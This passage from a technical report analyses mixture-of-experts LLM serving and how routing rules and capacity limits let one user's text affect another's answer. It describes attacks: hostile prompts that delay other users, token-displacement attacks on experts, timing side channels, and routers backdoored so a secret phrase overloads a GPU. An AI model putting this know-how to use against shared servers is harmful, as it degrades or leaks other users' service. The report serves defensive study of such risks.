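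An operator can make copies of the busy experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a unit of 32 GPUs for prefill, in which each GPU holds eight experts from each layer plus a duplicate of a popular one. The duplicates add 12.5% to the memory needed for experts. DeepSeek chooses which experts to copy from recent traffic and revises the choice about every ten minutes. For decode, it spreads 256 experts over 320 GPUs. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that the remaining 64 GPUs, a fifth of the total, hold copies of the busiest experts.

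Duplicating experts leaves routing independent because every copy has the same weights. Other users' traffic affects where an expert runs, but not which expert a token gets. Duplication does not always save time. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-30B, extra copies sped up prefill but slowed down decode.

### Delay remains shared

An attacker can still delay other users' requests on a dropless server. The delays that Huang and colleagues measured on Mixtral models spread over eight GPUs are the most serious objection to removing the limit. Models with more experts slowed down less on the same eight GPUs. For Qwen3-30B, the wait for the first token grew by 12% when half of the batch was hostile and by 22% when all of it was. But the effect grew with the number of GPUs. On 32 GPUs, the kind of scale at which companies serve large models, the increases were 53% and 115%.

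Huang and colleagues also estimated the effect on a provider that normally meets its response-time target for 99% of requests. An attack on eight GPUs would lower that share to between 86.4% and 98.6%, depending on the model. They calculated these figures from the usual spread of request lengths and did not observe them on a live service.

Moving experts between GPUs helps somewhat. Huang and colleagues scored how heavily hostile prompts loaded the busiest GPU. For Qwen3-30B on 32 GPUs, the score was 0.38 with a placement based on normal traffic and 0.33 once the balancing software had data from the attack. A placement designed against such prompts lowered it to 0.25. For Llama 4 Scout, which sends each token to only one routed expert, nothing they tried made any difference. They advise operators to be careful about spreading experts over many GPUs until better balancing methods exist.

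A shared capacity limit would cap the delay by dropping tokens, some of which may belong to the users the provider wants to protect. Those users would get faster answers, but ones altered by other customers' requests. For most purposes, a slow but otherwise correct answer is less harmful. Delays are also easier to detect, since they show up in ordinary monitoring and dropped tokens leave no sign in the text. Providers can respond to delays with rate limits or separate queues, neither of which affects routing.

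Removing the shared limit prevents information about one user's text from leaking through the content of another user's answer, but it may still leak through response times. The load on each expert depends on every user's text in the batch, so a user who shares the batch may learn from the waiting time that some GPU was overloaded. Nobody appears to have recovered another user's text from expert load by measuring response times alone.

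### Expert Threshold routing

In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare each token's score with a fixed number instead of ranking the token against others in the batch. This keeps most of the benefits of expert choice, namely an even load and a variable number of experts per token.

Each expert i has its own threshold cᵢ. In training, the software looks at all the scores for that expert in a batch and finds the one that would just make the cut if the expert took its fair share of tokens. The smaller of the two models that Sun and colleagues trained had 16 experts and batches of 524,288 tokens, so the fair share was 32,768 tokens and the cut-off was the 32,768th-highest score. If q is that score, the software updates the threshold after each batch:

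cᵢ ← 0.999·cᵢ + 0.001·q

This is an exponential moving average. Each new batch shifts the threshold very slightly, and the value reflects roughly the last thousand batches. The routing rule is then

expert i processes token t if rₜᵢ > cᵢ

where rₜᵢ is the router's score for the token at that expert. Suppose that the thresholds of two experts are 1.2 and 0.4. A token with scores of 1.5 and 0.1 goes only to the first expert, one with 1.3 and 0.6 goes to both, and one with 0.9 and 0.3 goes to neither. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token, so a token that passes no threshold still gets some computation.

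The thresholds no longer change during inference. Whether a token passes depends only on its own scores and these fixed thresholds, so the rule is batch-independent in the same sense as dropless token choice. The rule also doesn't use later tokens, which avoids the problem that made expert choice unsuitable for chatbots.

At the start of training, scores change quickly and a slow average lags behind them, so few tokens pass and many experts get too little to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore used ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps, while the averages settled, and then switched to thresholds. Without this warm-up, the smaller model ended with the same loss of 2.844, but its score on CORE, a collection of standard language tests, was 16.9 instead of 19.9.

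The larger model had 2.4 billion parameters, of which about 561 million were active for a typical token. Sun and colleagues trained it on 11.2 billion tokens of educational web text and compared it with three alternatives:

| Routing in training | Loss (lower is better) | CORE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 2.751 | 20.43 |
| Token choice | 2.687 | 22.31 |
| Expert choice over a large pool | 2.621 | 24.98 |
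| Expert Threshold | 2.620 | 25.14 |

Expert Threshold's loss was 0.067 lower than token choice's, which means it gave the correct next token a probability about 7% higher on average. Token choice would have needed about 1.6 times as much training text to catch up. Sun and colleagues also used thresholds to evaluate a model trained with expert choice, and it did as well as the one trained with thresholds. So a model trained with expert choice can switch to thresholds for serving without retraining, provided its training pool was large.

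The loss is better evidence than the CORE score. In the smaller models, two versions of token choice had almost identical losses, 2.893 and 2.892, but differed by 2.1 points on CORE, nearly as much as the 2.8 points separating the two methods here. The loss advantage appeared at both model sizes, but both are tiny by current standards, and the token-choice models used one routed expert per token, while models such as Qwen3 use eight. It is unknown whether the gain holds at that scale, and the comparison covers quality, not serving speed.

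Expert Threshold fixes the cut-off, so the load on each expert varies with the batch, whereas expert choice fixes the load and lets the cut-off vary. Over large training batches the variation was small, with experts processing about 6.5% of tokens on average, close to the target of 6.25%. The load will vary much more in a small decode batch. The total number of assignments can also grow, because a token can pass all 16 thresholds. With token choice, that total is always k·B·T, and only the distribution can go wrong. Text unlike the training data, or text written to exploit this, might therefore increase the total amount of work as well as its concentration. This appears to be untested.

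Sun and colleagues kept one limit to avoid running out of GPU memory. Each expert had to process between 0.5 and 1.5 times its fair share of every training batch, or 16,384 to 49,152 tokens in the smaller model. The software dropped tokens above the maximum and added padding to experts that fell below the minimum. In this report's terms, the maximum is a shared limit with C = 1.5, though the paper writes it as C = 0.5. This limit makes routing in training depend on the batch.

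The ceiling does not apply at inference, so the published method is batch-independent where it matters for users. Because the constraints are present only in training, Sun and colleagues check in the paper's appendix that they rarely took effect after the warm-up. If they had often done so, the model would have learned under conditions that don't occur in service. But an operator serving such a model would face the same memory shortage that led Sun and colleagues to add the ceiling, and copying it from the training code into the server would make users compete for places again.

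## Giving each sequence or customer its own capacity

Some operators cannot remove the limit on an expert's load. Their hardware may require arrays of a fixed size, or their GPUs may lack the memory for a sudden surge of tokens. The Kempner Institute's *Capacity and dispatch*, a guide to a library for training models, gives memory as a reason for the limit, because a capacity factor of 1.25 makes it predictable how much memory a GPU needs for incoming tokens under expert parallelism. These operators can keep the limit but apply it to each sequence separately, so that a user's tokens compete only with one another.

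### A limit for each sequence

From a sequence of T tokens, each expert accepts at most

limit per sequence = ceil(k·C·T / n)

tokens, where ceil means rounding up to a whole number. Apart from the rounding, this is the formula for a shared limit without B, the number of sequences in the batch. An expert may still process tokens from many sequences in one pass, but no sequence can use another's places.

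The rule is batch-independent as long as the software processes the whole sequence in one pass. Whether a token gets a place depends on its scores, the other tokens in its sequence and T. If a layer's input vectors depend only on the user's own text, so do its assignments and output vectors, and the same is true of every later layer.

Experts still drop tokens under separate limits, and can drop more than under a shared limit. In the earlier example with two users, two experts, k = 1 and C = 1, each expert now accepts ceil(1·1·2/2) = 1 token from each user. All four tokens prefer expert 1, so it processes a1 and b1 and drops a2 and b2, whichever request comes first. A shared limit would also have dropped two tokens. If A's tokens had preferred expert 2, a shared limit would have dropped none, because each expert would have had two places for two tokens. Separate limits would still have dropped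 a2 and b2, because neither user can use the place that the other leaves empty.

The same would have happened in the experiment where Hayes and colleagues shut six of a victim's tokens out of an expert with 20 places. If the victim's prompt made up an eighth of the batch, an equally tight separate limit would have given the prompt three places. No attacker could have taken them, but the expert would have dropped the other three tokens even without an attack. Separate limits also stop the attack by Yona and colleagues, because the probe and the victim's text never compete for the same place.

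In prefill, the separate limits still bound the load on each expert. B sequences of T tokens can send an expert at most B·ceil(k·C·T/n) tokens, which is C times the average apart from rounding. The limits also weaken the attack that Huang and colleagues used to slow servers down with repeated tokens. A prompt that repeats one token 4,096 times sends nearly all of its tokens to the same eight of 128 experts. At C = 1.25, each of those experts accepts 320 tokens and drops the other 92%, so the attack mostly degrades the attacker's own answer.

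### What short sequences lose

Separate limits waste places, and the waste is worst for short sequences. The figures below are calculated for k/n = 1/16 and C = 1.25, assuming that each token chooses a given expert with probability 1/16, independently of the other tokens.

| Tokens that compete | Average per expert | Places per expert | Assignments dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 5 | 9.6% |
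| 256 | 16 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1,024 | 64 | 80 | 0.1% |
| 4,096 | 256 | 320 | Less than 0.0001% |

Under this assumption, the number of tokens that choose a given expert, X, follows a binomial distribution. The share of tokens dropped is the average excess over the limit divided by the average load. For 64 tokens, the average excess is 0.386 and the average load is 4, so 9.6% of tokens are dropped.

In a batch of 64 sequences with 64 tokens each, separate limits give each expert five places per sequence, or 320 in all. A shared limit over the same 4,096 tokens also gives each expert 320 places, so both use the same memory. But the separate limits drop nearly a tenth of the assignments, while the shared limit drops almost none.

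The difference comes from chance variation, which is larger relative to the average in a small pool. With 64 tokens, the load on an expert has a standard deviation of 1.9, and the expert has one place more than its average load. With 4,096 tokens, the standard deviation is 15.5, and the expert has 64 more places than its average load. To drop less than 1% of a 64-token sequence's assignments, the operator would need eight places per expert (C = 2), and on average half of them would be empty.

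A long prompt loses very little in this calculation, so the loss seems to fall mostly on short questions. The loss is greater for real text, because its tokens' expert assignments are not independent of one another.

### Related text wants the same experts

Experts are useful partly because they specialise, and a single text tends to need the same specialists throughout. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a test for which they knew a good routing in advance. They trained small models with 32 experts and k = 4 on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. A reference router reserved four experts for each language and sent them the half of the tokens most typical of that language. The other half could go to any expert. Models with this router predicted text better than models with any of the learned routers they tried.

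Suppose an operator serves such a model with a capacity limit for each sequence. If the unreserved half of a German article spreads evenly over all 32 experts, each of the four German experts receives 4.5 times the average load. At C = 1.25, they drop 72% of the assignments they receive, or 41% of the article's total. The fraction dropped is the same for a longer article, because the limit grows in proportion to the load. If the limit were instead shared across a batch with equal amounts of all eight languages, the experts would drop nothing.

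Falke and colleagues' training experiments suggest the same conclusion, although they did not test limits at inference. They varied the number of sequences over which training encourages an even load, from one to 64. With one sequence, making the load more even directly reduced specialisation. With more sequences, the models could have both a more even load and more specialisation. The result held in models with 9.6 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens. Loss improved as the number of sequences rose from 4 to 16 to 64, although the load was about equally even in all three cases. It improved most on specialised text such as scientific papers and mathematics.

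They then limited the number of tokens each expert could accept from one device. The specialised models dropped so many tokens that balancing over many sequences lost its advantage, and strong balancing over few sequences now gave the lowest loss. A per-sequence limit therefore suits a model trained to spread every text evenly over the experts, but such training produces a weaker model.

The Kempner Institute library assigns places in text order, so it drops later tokens once an expert is full. In a long prompt that ends with the question, those may be the most important tokens. Keeping the highest-scoring tokens instead would avoid this, but whether an early token kept its place would then depend on later text, as in expert choice.

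### How large a pool expert choice needs

Expert choice shows the drawbacks of small pools more directly, because every expert takes its share of tokens from whatever pool it has. Sun and colleagues, who developed Expert Threshold routing, trained the same small model with expert choice over four pool sizes. The smallest, about 2,000 tokens, was a single sequence.

| Pool in training | Training loss | Validation loss | CORE |
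|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 2.874 | 2.910 | 17.91 |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.844 | 2.845 | 18.83 |
| 64,000 tokens | 2.836 | 2.841 | 18.75 |
| 512,000 tokens | 2.840 | 2.843 | 19.94 |

Most of the improvement in training loss comes between the first two rows, and there is none beyond 64,000 tokens. A pool therefore needs to hold several sequences, but not thousands.

The last two columns are harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues evaluated every model with fixed thresholds instead of the pool it had in training. This made little difference for the larger pools, whose cut-offs barely vary from one batch to the next. When the pool is a single sequence, the cut-off varies a lot, so a fixed threshold approximates it poorly. The single-sequence model's validation loss is 0.069 worse than that of the 64,000-token model, while its training loss is only 0.038 worse. Much of the extra 0.031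 probably comes from the switch to fixed thresholds.

The training losses are also problematic because expert choice leaks information about later tokens. With a single sequence, all the competitors come from the same text, which may make the single-sequence result look better than it is. The single-sequence pool also allocated experts strangely, giving the first token of a text about ten on average, compared with about two with thresholds.

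Even so, a pool of one sequence is not the better option in either column. Its validation loss of 2.910 is also worse than the 2.893 that Sun and colleagues measured for token choice, so it loses the quality advantage that makes expert choice attractive.

### The limit has no effect in decode

During decode, each sequence contributes one token per step, so T = 1. The per-sequence limit is then ceil(k·C/n), which is 1 for any C up to n/k, so the token is never dropped and routing is the same as in dropless token choice.

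As a result, no user loses anything during decode, but the limit no longer bounds each expert's total load. If tokens from 64 requests are all routed to the same expert in one step, that expert has to process all 64, which the limit was meant to prevent.

Giving each sequence its own capacity is wasteful when arrays have a fixed size. MaxText, Google's open library for training and running language models on TPUs, has a per-sequence limit, and it reserves places in its arrays for every combination of expert and sequence. With one token per sequence, n = 128 and k = 8, 94% of those places are wasted, the same share as with a shared limit that no batch can exceed. The matrix multiplication also uses the weights of all 128 experts, though sixteen tokens would need only about 82.

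This also means that the model treats the same text differently as a prompt and as an answer. Experts drop no tokens while the model is generating an answer. If the user continues the conversation and the server has to process that answer again as part of a prompt, experts may drop some of its tokens.

### Prompt chunks and cached prefixes

Serving software often splits a long prompt into chunks and processes them in separate passes, so that other users' answers do not have to wait for the whole prompt. The size of a chunk can depend on how much room the other requests leave. If the software computes the capacity limit from the tokens in the current pass, as MaxText does, the server's load affects routing again.

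Suppose k/n = 1/16 and C = 1.25, and five tokens of a 64-token prompt choose expert 1, all of them in the first half. If the server processes the prompt whole, expert 1 has five places and accepts all five tokens. If the server is busy and splits the prompt into two chunks of 32, expert 1 has ceil(2.5) = 3 places in each chunk. It drops two tokens from the first chunk and leaves all three places in the second empty. Other users' traffic has therefore changed the result, even though none of their tokens competed for a place.

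Prefix caching causes a similar problem. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, and a server can store the attention keys and values for that text. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the Switch model of Fedus and colleagues, callers should supply only the tokens the model has not processed yet. If 48 tokens of a 64-token prompt are in the cache, the other 16 form a separate, shorter sequence with ceil(1.25) = 2 places per expert. Whether the prefix is still in the cache depends on recent traffic.

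The stored values may also come from another request with the same opening. That request's length determined its limit, so its experts may have dropped different tokens from the opening. If customers share the cache, the length of one customer's prompt can then affect another's answer.

The operator can avoid both problems by counting from the start of the sequence. For each expert, the software keeps a running count of the tokens it has accepted from that sequence, and the expert accepts the token at position t only if

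count so far < ceil(k·C·t / n)

The decision depends only on the text up to position t. It is the same whether the token arrives in a long prompt, a short chunk or a decode step, as long as the software handles tokens strictly in order and stores the counts with the keys and values. A cached prefix is safe to reuse because its counts do not depend on what followed it.

This rule has its own drawbacks. With the numbers above, each expert can accept only one of the first twelve tokens. If tokens chose experts independently, the experts would drop about 28% of those tokens' assignments. Allowing a few extra places at the start would reduce this loss. The rule also limits how much of an expert one sequence can use over time, but not the expert's load in one step, because many sequences may use their remaining places at the same expert simultaneously.

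### Per-sequence limits are rare in serving

MaxText appears to be the clearest public example of a true per-sequence limit. Its code rounds the average load up to a whole number, multiplies it by C, and counts assignments separately for each sequence. A comment in the code gives an example with four experts, k = 2 and one place per expert. The first token goes to experts 0 and 1. The second is routed to experts 1 and 3, but expert 1 is full, so only expert 3 processes it. The inference version can also divide a sequence into equal parts and apply the limit within each, which makes the pools smaller.

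MaxText does not depend on this method, however. Its *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration* lists four dropless options alongside this one, which drops tokens and usually has C between 1.0 and 1.25. When serving through vLLM, MaxText passes the tokens of all sequences to a separate optimised routine without a capacity limit.

Other libraries come close to a per-sequence limit without clearly having one. Hugging Face's version of the Switch model limits each expert to 64 tokens by default, and can instead compute the limit from the sequence length. It is unclear from the documentation whether the sequences in a batch share that limit. MindSpore, Huawei's framework, has a setting for the number of tokens in a group, but a group is not necessarily one user's text. In NVIDIA's *core.transformer.moe.moe_utils*, part of a library for training large models, the function that sets the limit takes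 only the total number of input tokens, so it cannot distinguish between sequences.

No major serving engine appears to offer a per-sequence limit to isolate users. There is little reason to on GPUs, since dropless inference gives the same independence without dropping tokens.

### A budget of experts for each sequence

A router can also set a total number of experts for each sequence and divide it among the tokens. *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, SeqTopK. It takes the scores of all T tokens in a sequence for all n experts and keeps the k·T highest, rather than the k highest for each token, so a token can get more or fewer than k experts.

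Suppose there are three experts and k = 2. The first token's scores are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the second's are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Token choice gives each token two experts. SeqTopK keeps the four highest of the six scores, so the first token gets one expert and the second gets three. The idea is that a second expert would add little for the first token, because one expert has nearly all of its score. In OLMoE, which normally uses eight experts per token, Wen and colleagues found that cutting the number to four or six hardly changed the predictions for about 60% of tokens.

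For generation, Wen and colleagues use an online version that stores the scores of earlier tokens in an "Expert Cache." When the token at position m arrives, the software finds the k·m highest scores in the sequence so far, and the token gets each expert whose score for it is among them. Earlier tokens keep the experts they had. Every token gets at least one expert and at most k + 2.

The online rule uses only the user's own text, so it is batch-independent. Splitting the prompt into chunks doesn't affect routing if the software applies the rule to every token in order. If the software instead ranked all the tokens in each chunk together, the chunk boundaries would affect routing again.

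Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE with several routing methods and tested it on mathematics, programming, summarisation and legal tasks. The scores below are averages over five tests.

| Experts per token (k) | Same number for every token | Budget shared by the batch | Budget per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.74 | 29.45 | 31.49 |
| 4 | 24.70 | 24.99 | 27.25 |
| 2 | 14.49 | 16.17 | 22.04 |

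Confining competition to a sequence did better here than pooling across the batch. The batch-wide method was most accurate when the evaluation batch was the same size as the training batch, which is the result shown in the table, and it got worse as the batch grew. The gain from SeqTopK at k = 8 is modest. On one of the programming tests, it is three more correct answers out of 164. The gain is much larger at k = 2, but few operators would run OLMoE with a quarter of its usual experts.

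The overhead is small. In the Hugging Face library, generation slowed from 141.2 to 139.4 tokens per second, and peak memory rose by under 1%. Wen and colleagues did not report a test in a serving engine with many users.

SeqTopK does not replace a capacity limit, because it bounds the total number of experts a sequence uses but not the load on any one expert. The bound on the total is also weaker than Wen and colleagues claim. They write that the first m tokens never activate more than k·m experts, but this can fail. Suppose there are three experts and k = 1. The first token's scores are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so it gets one expert. The second token's scores are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. Two of these are the highest so far, so it gets two experts. The two tokens have then activated three experts in total, when the claimed limit is two. Each token is still capped at k + 2 experts, so at k = 8 the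 excess is at most 25%.

### Soft MoE

Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, avoid drops within a sequence by mixing tokens instead of choosing among them. Each expert in their design, Soft MoE, has p slots, and each slot holds a weighted average of all the tokens in one sequence. The weight of token i in slot j is

exp(xᵢ·φⱼ) / Σ exp(xₘ·φⱼ)

where xᵢ is the token's vector, φⱼ is a vector that the model learns for the slot, and the sum runs over all tokens m of the sequence. The experts process the slots. Each token then receives a weighted average of all the slots' outputs, with weights from the same products xᵢ·φⱼ, this time rescaled to sum to one over the slots.

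In Soft MoE, every token contributes to every slot, so no token is dropped. Each expert processes exactly p slots per sequence, so none can be overloaded. Other users' text has no effect on the result. Unlike in dropless token choice, the load is the same whatever the text contains, so an attacker could learn nothing about another user's text from how busy an expert is.

Puigcerver and colleagues discuss independence under the heading of per-sequence determinism. They write that when a model with a capacity limit routes tokens from several sequences in one group, the tokens compete for places, so the result is predictable only for the batch as a whole. They add that larger groups usually perform better because routing has more freedom, but require more computation. The pooling calculation and the results of Sun and colleagues are consistent with that remark.

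Soft MoE worked well on images. One Soft MoE model took 4.8 milliseconds per image, while a model without experts that does about three times as much computation took 8.6. The Soft MoE model was also slightly more accurate on ImageNet after fine-tuning, at 89.2% against 88.9%. Soft MoE's speed stayed roughly constant as the number of experts rose from 8 to 4,096.

This design does not work for chatbots, because its averages include later tokens. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this problem and Lory, a related design for text. Lory merges the experts into one network for each segment of a text, using the previous segment to decide the mixture. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.9% better than that of a comparable model without experts. The mixture depends only on the user's own text, but each sequence in a batch would need its own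 merged network, so requests could not share one set of weights.

### Separate batches for each customer

The simplest way to isolate customers is never to put them in the same batch. This works with any routing rule, including a shared limit or expert choice. It also stops attacks that don't involve experts, such as the one by Foerster and colleagues, which exploits a rounding scale computed over the whole batch.

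The overhead is highest in decode, where the GPU spends most of its time fetching experts' weights. The figures below use the formula for the number of distinct experts in a batch, assuming n = 128, k = 8, uniform routing and 64 requests in total.

| Batches | Requests in each | Experts fetched per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 126 |
| 4 | 16 | 330 |
| 16 | 4 | 466 |
| 64 | 1 | 512 |

With four customers, the GPU fetches 2.6 times as many experts to generate the same number of tokens. Oncescu and colleagues found that the decode time of Qwen3-30B's MoE layers rose in line with the number of experts in use, so these layers would take roughly 2.6 times as long. The GPU would also fetch the rest of the model's weights four times instead of once. One customer's requests may resemble one another and share more experts than the formula assumes, which would somewhat reduce the number of expert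 fetches.

Separation wastes much less GPU capacity in prefill, where a few long prompts can keep a GPU busy with arithmetic. It also wastes little when a customer has enough traffic to fill large batches alone, but a great deal when a customer has only one request at a time. If the batches take turns on the same GPUs, customers can still delay one another, and only separate hardware prevents that.

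A customer account may also be too broad a unit for isolating requests. A company that runs a chatbot may send thousands of people's messages through a single account. A batch reserved for that account protects the company from other companies' requests, but its own users still share expert capacity with one another.

An operator could instead keep one large batch and give each customer a capacity limit within it, based on the number of tokens that customer has in the pass. The GPU would fetch each expert once. The limit would have some effect in decode, where a customer with 64 requests in a step would have five places per expert and, by the earlier calculation, lose 9.6% of its assignments. But the customer's own requests would compete with each other for places, and which of them run together depends on the scheduler. Other customers' traffic affects the scheduler, so that traffic could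 still change an answer.

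## Keeping a shared limit but ranking or shuffling the tokens

A shared limit wastes fewer places than separate limits and also bounds each expert's load during decode. Some designers therefore keep the shared limit and change the rule that decides which tokens a full expert drops.

### Why keep a shared limit

*Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) reports that a layer can take 4.6 times as long when 95% of tokens go to a single expert as when the load is even. A limit bounds this delay whatever its cause, so the software does not have to recognise hostile text. Huang and colleagues considered filtering out suspiciously predictable prompts, but a filter strict enough to catch their attack would also reject ordinary code. Nor would a filter help if the router itself were compromised. In *Trigger the Straggler* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tampered with routers so that a secret phrase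 sent most tokens to one GPU, which made the slowest waits for a first token 1.43 times as long.

A limit also lets software fix the size of its arrays. NVIDIA's training library still has a mode that drops tokens, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). In this mode the library can pad every expert's input to the limit, so it can use CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it.

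First-come assignment makes a limit more harmful than necessary. *Scalable and Efficient MoE Training for Multitask Multilingual Models* (Kim, Awan and colleagues, 2021) points out that it favours the beginning of the batch, so whole sentences near the end may get no expert at all. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on an early series of open models, found few drops on general web text and code, even after position 1,500. But the experts dropped a large share of the later tokens in multilingual text and in instructions, and instructions are much of what people send to chatbots.

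### Priority by router score

Riquelme and colleagues introduced the main alternative, Batch Prioritized Routing, in 2021. It gives each token a priority equal to its highest router score:

s(x) = maxᵢ gᵢ(x)

The software sorts all the tokens in the batch by the priority score s and goes through them in that order, first assigning every token's first choice and then every second choice. When an expert fills up, the tokens left out are those with the lowest priority.

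The method needs no retraining. Riquelme and colleagues applied it to image models that they had already trained with first-come assignment. Each token in these models is a small patch of an image. With places for only 15% to 30% of the patches, the largest of these models was still about as accurate as a model without experts. At C = 0.5, the same model did 26% less computation but ran only about 5% faster, and its accuracy on a large internal image collection fell from 60.6% to 59.4%.

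In 2025, He and colleagues brought the idea to inference in language models, but with a different ranking. Their method, Token Drop, ranks the tokens routed to each expert by their scores for that expert. Suppose expert 3 has one place left and is the second choice for two tokens. The first token scores 0.7 for its first choice and 0.2 for expert 3, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.4. Batch Prioritized Routing gives the place to the first token because 0.7 is the highest score. Token Drop gives it to the second, which scores higher for expert 3. Riquelme and colleagues had described a similar ranking but had not tried it.

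He and colleagues compared four rules on OLMoE, scoring each by its average over eight standard language tests. With no limit, the model scores 64.0.

| Which tokens a full expert keeps | C = 2 | C = 1.5 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest | 60.8 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| The latest | 60.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| A random selection | 61.3 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Those with the highest scores | 64.0 | 63.1 | 61.1 |

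Keeping the latest tokens is almost as bad as keeping the earliest, so the problem with first-come assignment is not simply that late tokens matter more. Ranking by score is better at every limit, and at C = 2 it does not reduce performance on average.

At C = 1.5, the average gap between random selection and arrival order is 4.0 points, of which 2.5 come from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because arrival order scored better on HellaSwag at C = 1 than at C = 1.5. Ranking by score beat the other rules on all eight tests at C = 1.5, so its advantage does not depend on HellaSwag. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranking by score still lost 2.5 points at C = 1.5 and 4.7 at C = 1.

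Researchers are still exploring ranking for use in training. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026) describes a method in which an expert ranks its candidate tokens by similarity, so it can keep an informative token without processing everything that came before it.

### How much faster inference becomes

He and colleagues report their largest speed-up for Mixtral. At C = 1.5, Token Drop dropped about 12% of the assignments and made the whole model 1.87 times as fast. The model's average score over nine tests fell from 74.3 to 73.8.

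The hardware setup for Mixtral favoured the method. He et al. used eight Nvidia H20 GPUs with one of the model's eight experts on each, so one busy expert could hold up all the other GPUs. OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE were tested with eight or ten experts per GPU, so busy and idle experts on the same GPU partly offset each other and the gains were smaller. OLMoE's MoE layers, for example, became about 30% faster.

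The batches were also very large, at about 8,000 sequences of 512 tokens, or four million tokens in total. He et al. varied the workload size for a DeepSeek-V2 model at C = 2 and measured speed-ups from 1.09 to 1.27 times. The smallest workload, which still had about 800,000 tokens, had the lowest speed-up. These are prefill workloads, and in decode a limit that only trims a busy expert's load saves little time.

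The comparison also leaves out the better dropless systems, such as servers that duplicate busy experts, as DeepSeek's does, although He and colleagues object that duplicates take extra resources. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* describes another option, in which an overloaded GPU passes its excess tokens to the least-loaded GPUs. Every token is still processed by the experts selected for it. How much advantage dropping tokens has over such systems is unknown, but it is probably smaller than 1.87 times.

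### Using the places left empty

Dropping tokens from busy experts doesn't give idle experts more work, so He and colleagues added a second method, Expanded Drop. Each token becomes a candidate for all the experts on its own GPU as well as its usual k experts, and each expert then keeps its highest-scoring candidates up to its limit. The extra candidates require no communication between GPUs, and a token may end up with more than k experts.

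Router scores help to explain why this works. He and colleagues found that they decline gradually after the first few experts, so an expert just outside a token's top k is often nearly as suitable as the last one inside it. Expanded Drop recovered most of the lost quality, and for Mixtral slightly more than all of it:

| Model | C | No limit | Token Drop | Expanded Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 2 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
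| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1.5 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| Mixtral | 1.5 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 74.5 |

Expanded Drop made Mixtral 1.85 times as fast, almost the same speedup as Token Drop. The largest loss was on arithmetic word problems, where DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score fell from 66.4 to 62.7 with Token Drop and to 64.1 with Expanded Drop.

Expanded Drop isolates requests less well than Token Drop. Under Token Drop, other users have no effect on a request as long as none of its experts is full. Under Expanded Drop, they also affect how many extra experts its tokens get, because that depends on how much room is left. A request on GPU 3 can also use that GPU's experts as extras, so the same text could get a different answer if the scheduler put it on GPU 5.

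A third variant sets the limit for each GPU instead of each expert. Suppose a GPU holds two experts with 100 places each, and the router sends 130 tokens to one and 60 to the other. Limits on each expert would drop 30 tokens. A limit of 200 for the whole GPU drops none, and the GPU still stays within the 200 tokens it has room for. On Qwen3, which averages 75.6 without a limit, Expanded Drop with a GPU-level limit at C = 1 scored 74.8 and ran 1.31 times as fast. With expert-level limits at C = 1.5, it scored 73.9 and ran 1.23 times as fast. With a GPU-level limit, however, a user's token may lose its place when the GPU is full, even if few tokens were sent to its expert.

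He and colleagues apply all these limits separately to the tokens that start out on each GPU, to avoid extra communication. A user therefore competes only with requests the scheduler has placed on the same GPU. An attacker's requests must be on that GPU too, which is harder to arrange than sharing a batch, but the victim can't control whether it happens.

Rules that consider more than the score can also favour some users over others. In a model that reads images, He and colleagues found it best to drop image tokens before text tokens. In one typical query, 576 of the 607 tokens came from the image, and many were redundant. At C = 1, the model's score on a test of visual perception fell from 1,358 to 1,347 when image tokens were dropped first, and to 1,248 when neither kind had priority. Under this rule, a user of a shared server who sent an image would lose places to users who sent only text.

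### A "stable" rule can still let one user displace another

He and colleagues call ranking by score stable. That is correct, apart from ties, but it concerns only the order of the batch.

For example, a layer might have two experts, with k = 1 and C = 1. The victim sends v1, which scores 0.7 for expert 1, and v2, which scores highest for expert 2. The attacker sends two tokens that score 0.95 and 0.9 for expert 1. The batch has four tokens, so each expert has two places, but three tokens score highest for expert 1.

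| Order of the requests | First come | Highest score first |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, attacker | Expert 1 keeps v1 | Expert 1 drops v1 |
| Attacker, victim | Expert 1 drops v1 | Expert 1 drops v1 |

If the server had processed the victim's request alone, expert 1 would have had one place and v1 would have taken it. With the attacker present, v1 loses its place in both possible orders, whereas first-come assignment would have protected the victim in one of them. With ranking by score, an attacker therefore needs tokens with high scores but no longer needs a favourable position in the batch.

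An attacker with a local copy of the model can find such tokens. Yona and colleagues used them to fill an expert's places in their attack on expert choice. They generated short pieces of text at random and kept those containing a token that scored at least 0.85 for the chosen expert. Long sequences with many such tokens were harder to find, and the other tokens in them disturbed the routing of the victim's text. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack on Token Drop.

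### Why no ranking rule can isolate users

The example is not peculiar to ranking by score. Suppose each expert has L places, fewer than the number of tokens in the batch, and drops a token only when it is full. Then some token's assignment depends on other users' requests, whatever rule decides who gets the places:

1. Take a batch in which more than L tokens choose the same expert, with no single request supplying more than L of them. The expert must drop at least one token. Call it t, and call the request it belongs to R.
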